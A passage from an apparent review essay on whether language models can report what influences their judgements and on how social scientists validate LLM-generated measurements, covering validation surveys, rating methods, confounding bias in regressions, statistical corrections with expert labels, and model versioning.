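Even if the verdict follows from the written reasons, a cue may have affected which reasons the model wrote. If Markey comes first in the prompt, the model might list three liberal votes by him and only one by Booker, then correctly conclude that this evidence favours Markey. Each step would look sound, but the order of the names would have decided the result. She can check for this by swapping the names and comparing the lists of votes as well as the verdicts.

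Reasoning may also make reports about weights more accurate. When Atkinson and colleagues let their largest Qwen3 model reason before reporting, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even at the stage when the reports it gave without reasoning were poor. They had trained the model without reasoning, and they tested this on only one training run. The model may have reasoned through imaginary choices and inferred its weights from them, which would be a useful way to produce a report but wouldn't require direct access to the weights.

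### Attributes and training sources

All the weights in these experiments apply to attributes or to pieces of a prompt. None of the experiments involves asking a model how much a newspaper or an encyclopedia in its training data contributed to an answer. Li and colleagues mention summaries of influential training examples only as something that future models might learn to produce.

The closest test concerns how models balance memory against the prompt. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as "the capital of France is Rome", and used the activations to measure how strongly the models represented the remembered answer and the false one. They sorted these strengths into three levels, showed the models some labelled examples, and asked them to predict the level for new cases. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were right between 42% and 54% of the time, which the researchers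 took as evidence of introspection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the task doesn't require introspection. They trained a simple predictor on the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or any later activations. It was right between 48% and 57% of the time and did at least as well as the models in every comparison. They suspect that it detects how common the names are, which would help because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. A model could likewise often be right in saying that it relied on memory for a famous senator and on the supplied documents for an obscure one, without any information about what it did in either case.

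Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell where an influence came from. In some trials they steered the activations towards a concept, and in others they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often tell steered trials from normal ones. But neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of influence apart when it had to choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change. If a model can't tell an instruction in its prompt from a change to its activations, there is little reason to trust it to distinguish the influence of two newspapers that it saw in training.

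A model can know about a source without giving it any weight. ChatGPT could define the existing ideology scales correctly, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that its training data included them. But the model could have learned a definition from a single encyclopedia article without seeing any senator's score. Similarly, a model that writes "according to the *Boston Globe*" may be repeating a phrase from its training text, whether or not the newspaper's articles affected its verdict.

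To test a model's reports about its sources, a researcher would need to know how much weight each source has. She could write articles about fictional politicians for two invented newspapers, then train one copy of an open model on both newspapers and two more copies on one newspaper each. A newspaper's leave-one-out weight would be the difference between the first copy's verdicts and those of the copy trained without that newspaper. She could then ask the first copy which newspaper its judgement depends on and compare its answer with the weights. As with the invented registers, she would also have to repeat the experiment with the newspapers' names swapped.

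## How researchers validate such measurements, and whether that can replace knowing the weights

Most political scientists who use language models check whether the model's scores agree with some other measurement, and use the scores if they do. They rarely retrain the models or search them for circuits. The value of checking agreement depends on how well they do it, and on whether agreement is enough when nobody knows what the scores depend on.

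### Validation in leading journals

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined eight leading journals: three in political science, three in sociology, *Nature Human Behaviour*, and the psychology papers in *PNAS*. Of 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025, 246 contained a keyword such as "GPT" or "Llama". Two coders kept the papers in which researchers prompted a language model for a number or category to measure a social concept, such as ideology or sentiment, and generally left out papers about the models' own behaviour.

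The remaining 27 papers, none from the sociology journals, contained 50 measurement tasks. In 47 of the tasks, researchers used the model to label or score data.

| Practice | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|
| The prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase, without defining it | 29 |
| Researchers compared the scores with another measure of the same concept | 39 (38 in the paper's figure) |
| They used human labels or survey answers for that comparison | 30 |
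| They reported only one kind of validation | 28 |
| They reported no validation | 8 |
| They explained how they turned the model's text into a number or category | 6 |

Five of the eight unvalidated tasks produced data for a paper's main analysis.

The comparisons also vary in quality. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf program, such as one that counts emotional words, but in six of these they hadn't checked that the program worked on their texts. In another case, people had labeled 50 of the 68,000 posts. If a model matched 45 of those 50 labels, its accuracy on all the posts could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. A category that makes up 1% of the posts would probably not appear among the 50.

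Agreement with another measure is called convergent validity. Desai and colleagues recommend combining it with other tests, such as whether the scores cover every aspect of the concept or predict what they should. The most relevant test here is discriminant validity, which checks whether the scores measure something other than the intended concept. One of the survey's examples is the search by Di Leo and colleagues for their benchmark data in a web archive. For senators, a simple version would check whether the model's scale follows the amount of press coverage within each party.

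The survey covers every qualifying paper in these journals, so sampling error isn't a concern, but its counts depend heavily on one person's judgement because the main coder coded about half of the papers and then reviewed the other coder's half. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, has similar findings. Of the 93 papers it covers that test language models as annotators or give advice on using them, 85 recommend the practice at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregard validation.

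### Comparisons and direct ratings

Agreement with human judgement also depends on how researchers get a number from the model. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* tested this on survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements, and statements from congressional hearings. People had already compared pairs of these texts, for example by choosing the more negative of two advertisements. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to those choices to produce the reference scale. Five open language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters either compared the same pairs or rated each text from 1 to 9.

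Pairwise comparisons produced better scales than plain ratings, because the models used only a few of the nine possible ratings. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, rated most of the advertisements either 1 or 8. But the probabilities behind a rating contain more information than the rating itself. Suppose a model gives one text a 60% chance of an 8, 30% of a 7 and 10% of a 6, and gives another a 60% chance of an 8 and 40% of a 9. Both texts get a plain rating of 8, but their probability-weighted averages are 7.5 and 8.4.

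With this averaging, direct ratings did as well as comparisons or better at putting the texts in order. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-72B when the prompt included five examples, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property measured | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, averaged ratings | Typical error, comparisons | Typical error, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
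| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The last two columns show that comparisons placed the texts closer to their reference positions than ratings did on two of the three properties. This matters to a researcher who needs the distances between texts. Part of the advantage may arise because the reference scale is also a Bradley-Terry fit to pairwise choices.

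It isn't clear that the result extends to senators. The models were given every text, whereas a model that compares Markey with Booker must rely on what it learned in training. In the test on Japanese and South Korean parties, where models also relied on their training, they were much better at choosing among parties than at placing one party on a scale. The averaging also requires the probability of every possible rating, but for GPT-4o, the list of probabilities that OpenAI returns was usually missing at least one of the nine numbers.

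### Whether agreement is enough

One position holds that an instrument only has to agree with good criteria. Political scientists already apply this standard to people. Nobody knows how much the executives in the 2014 survey of federal agencies relied on experience, gossip or the *Washington Post*. If a model's scores agree with the executives' scores, it seems arbitrary to demand an account of the model's evidence but not of theirs.

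Desai and colleagues reply that people who interpret a vague concept usually share some training, or at least represent an identifiable group, while a model's interpretation is "an opaque aggregation of patterns in training data". Whatever the executives relied on, their answers measure an agency's reputation among federal executives in 2014, and there is no such description of what a model's answers measure. The survey also averages the answers of many people, so their individual errors partly cancel out in a way that the errors in three runs of one model can't.

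Researchers seldom stop at ranking senators by their scores. They usually put the scores into a regression, where an error can distort the results if it is related to another variable in the analysis.

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether more liberal senators raise more money. Let $I$ be a senator's true ideology, with higher values more liberal, and let $C$ be the amount of news coverage the senator gets. The two are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The model's score mixes them:

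$$S = I + 0.5\,C$$

Donations depend on ideology with effect $\alpha$, on coverage with effect $\gamma$, and on other things unrelated to either. A regression of donations on the score then gives the slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(D, S)}{\text{Var}(S)} = \frac{\alpha + 0.5\,\gamma}{1.25}$$

| True effect of ideology | True effect of coverage | Effect of ideology according to the regression |
|---|---|---|
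| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, ideology has no effect on donations, but the regression assigns it part of the effect of coverage. Adding more senators would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The score would also pass validation easily, because its correlation with true ideology is 0.89, higher than the correlation between ChatGPT's scale and votes within either party.

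Better agreement reduces the problem slowly. If ideology has no effect and all of the score's error comes from coverage, a score with correlation $r$ to true ideology shows a false effect of $\gamma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ per standard deviation of the score. With $\gamma = 1$, the false effect is 0.45 at a correlation of 0.89, 0.31 at 0.95, and 0.14 at 0.99.

The researcher could fix the example by adding coverage to the regression, which gives exactly the right effect for ideology. She doesn't need to know that coverage has a weight of 0.5, or which articles taught the model to respond to it. But she has to suspect that coverage affects the score and be able to measure it. A list of the cues that sway a model would therefore be useful even without numerical weights. (The coefficient for coverage would still be wrong. In the second row of the table, it would be 0.5 instead of 1.)

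The same problem could arise in Wu's study of federal agencies. If news coverage made an agency look more liberal to the models and also drew DOGE's attention, part of the apparent effect of ideology on layoffs would be due to coverage. His controls for budget and staff would remove this bias only to the extent that bigger agencies get more coverage. A survey of human experts, such as executives who read the news, could have the same flaw.

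### How often errors change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, had 18 language models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A conclusion counted as correct if it matched the one from human labels. Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models in half. For some models, the error rate was over 65% on tasks such as classifying ideology, compared with about 5% for detecting humour.

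These rates partly reflect the strict definition of an error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the estimates may be nearly the same. The error rate approached 70% close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Newer models may do better, but the researchers found that the task predicted the risk of error better than the model's accuracy did.

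They also showed how easily a researcher could cheat. Choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings was enough to find a "significant" effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. They therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

### A statistical correction

Researchers can remove this kind of bias without knowing where it comes from, provided they can find the right answer for some of the items. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it works like this:

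1. Have the language model score every document.
2. Draw a random sample, in which each document has a known probability $\pi$ of selection, and have experts label it.
3. Replace each score with a corrected one:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's score, $Y_i$ is the expert's label, and $R_i$ is 1 for documents in the sample and 0 for the rest.

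4. Use the corrected scores as the outcome in the regression.

Suppose experts label one speech in ten, and the model scores ten similar speeches 0.6 when the right value is 0.5. The nine unlabeled speeches keep their score of 0.6. To account for their unmeasured errors, researchers divide the labeled speech's error of 0.1 by the sampling rate of 0.1 and subtract the result from its score, which gives 0.6 − 0.1/0.1 = −0.4. That makes no sense as a score for that speech, but the average of all ten is (9 × 0.6 − 0.4)/10 = 0.5, which is correct.

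This works no matter how bad the model is, because $R_i/\pi$ averages 1 and the model's score cancels out. A better model makes the corrections smaller and the final estimate more precise. In the full method, a second predictor is trained on the expert labels to improve the scores before the correction. It is never trained on the labels of the documents it is predicting, because that would make its predictions look more accurate than they are. It can also help to use the model's full probabilities instead of only its top label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this can noticeably change how precise the final estimate is.

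In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the model's labels were 90% accurate, but uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They tested a correction that uses expert labels on 18 real datasets. In one, a language model detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, but the uncorrected estimate of its prevalence was off by 9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With the correction and 100 expert labels, that figure rose to 96.2%.

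The gain over using the expert labels alone was modest. In a test on congressional bills, the correction reduced the typical error by 14%, about as much as having experts label a third more bills. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of false negatives, where a study misses a real effect, by up to 60 percentage points. In many cases, 100 human labels alone gave the best protection against false positives.

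Egami and colleagues designed their correction for outcomes, so the donations example, where the score is a predictor, needs a different version. If experts could label one senator in ten, using the corrected scores directly in the regression would shrink a true effect of 1 to about 0.31, because the large corrections add so much noise. The researcher should instead correct the averages that the regression uses to compute the slope, which are the average of the squared score and the average of the score times donations. *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of lecture slides, points to a 2024 framework by Egami and colleagues for predicted variables in general. But with 102 senators, labeling one in ten gives only about ten labels, too few for a useful estimate.

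### When there is no accepted true value

The correction needs right answers for the sample. Experts can use a codebook to produce them when the question is whether an advertisement attacks an opponent, but nobody has them for ideology, such as how liberal Markey really is.

If the researcher treated DW-NOMINATE as the truth, the correction would estimate what she would have found with DW-NOMINATE. Those scores already cover every senator, so she wouldn't need the language model. She could also ask experts to place a sample of senators. But if coverage influences the experts as much as it influences the model, their labels also equal $I + 0.5\,C$. The model's scores then match the experts' labels, so the correction changes nothing, and the regression still estimates an effect of 0.4 when the true effect is zero.

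Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address a milder form of the problem. In their method, ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert labels a random subset of it, which can include more of the cases where the coders disagree. The expert's labels are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. But they define the true value as the label that the expert procedure would assign. It is a further assumption that this procedure captures the concept itself, and more labelling cannot test it.

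Human labels can also be worse than the model's. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* examined 60 pairs of survey answers about immigration on which Qwen-2.5-72B and the human reference scale strongly disagreed. Four people, two of them authors of the study, judged the pairs without knowing which ordering was the model's. The majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference scale on one, and there was no clear winner on the other 18. The judges often disagreed with each other, so this isn't decisive, but correcting the model towards the reference scale would probably have made these scores worse.

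In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) say that researchers who use such measurements in a later analysis must collect validation data and model the errors. Where that is impossible, they advise against using the measurements this way.

Requiring a true value to check against would rule out a good deal of ordinary political science on ideology, since older scales don't have one either. A less drastic option is to repeat the regression with scales that probably have different errors, such as one from votes and one from donors. If they all give a similar effect, press coverage is a less likely explanation. This is weaker than the statistical correction, because all the scales could share a bias. It also can't help with a new property that no other scale measures, such as how much an agency produces knowledge.

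### Model versions and open models

A validation result applies only to the model tested, and companies change and withdraw their models. Suppose one version gives coverage a weight of 0.2 and the next gives it 0.8. A senator whose coverage is two standard deviations above average would score 0.4 above her true ideology with the old version and 1.6 above it with the new one. Someone who used the old version in spring and the new one in autumn would conclude that she had become more liberal.

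Published papers often lack the details readers need to check for this. Desai and colleagues found that researchers who used commercial models often reported a product name such as "ChatGPT" instead of an exact version. Researchers described the settings that control how the model chooses its words, such as the amount of randomness, for only 26 of the 50 tasks.

With an open model, a researcher can keep a file of the fixed parameters and run the same comparisons years later without unannounced changes to the model. She can also read the probabilities needed for averaged ratings and use methods that require activations or gradients. An open model can be as accurate as a closed one. When models rated the campaign advertisements, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scale was 0.917, and that of the open model Qwen-2.5-72B was 0.918.

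A model with fixed parameters keeps its errors, and its knowledge stops at the end of its training text. Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers can rule out leakage, where the model has already seen the data it is supposed to predict, only if the parameters are public and the developers have documented the training data. Llama 3.3 meets only the first condition, while Olmo 3 meets both. A researcher using Olmo 3 to predict votes on gun control can search the training text for those votes before trusting the result.
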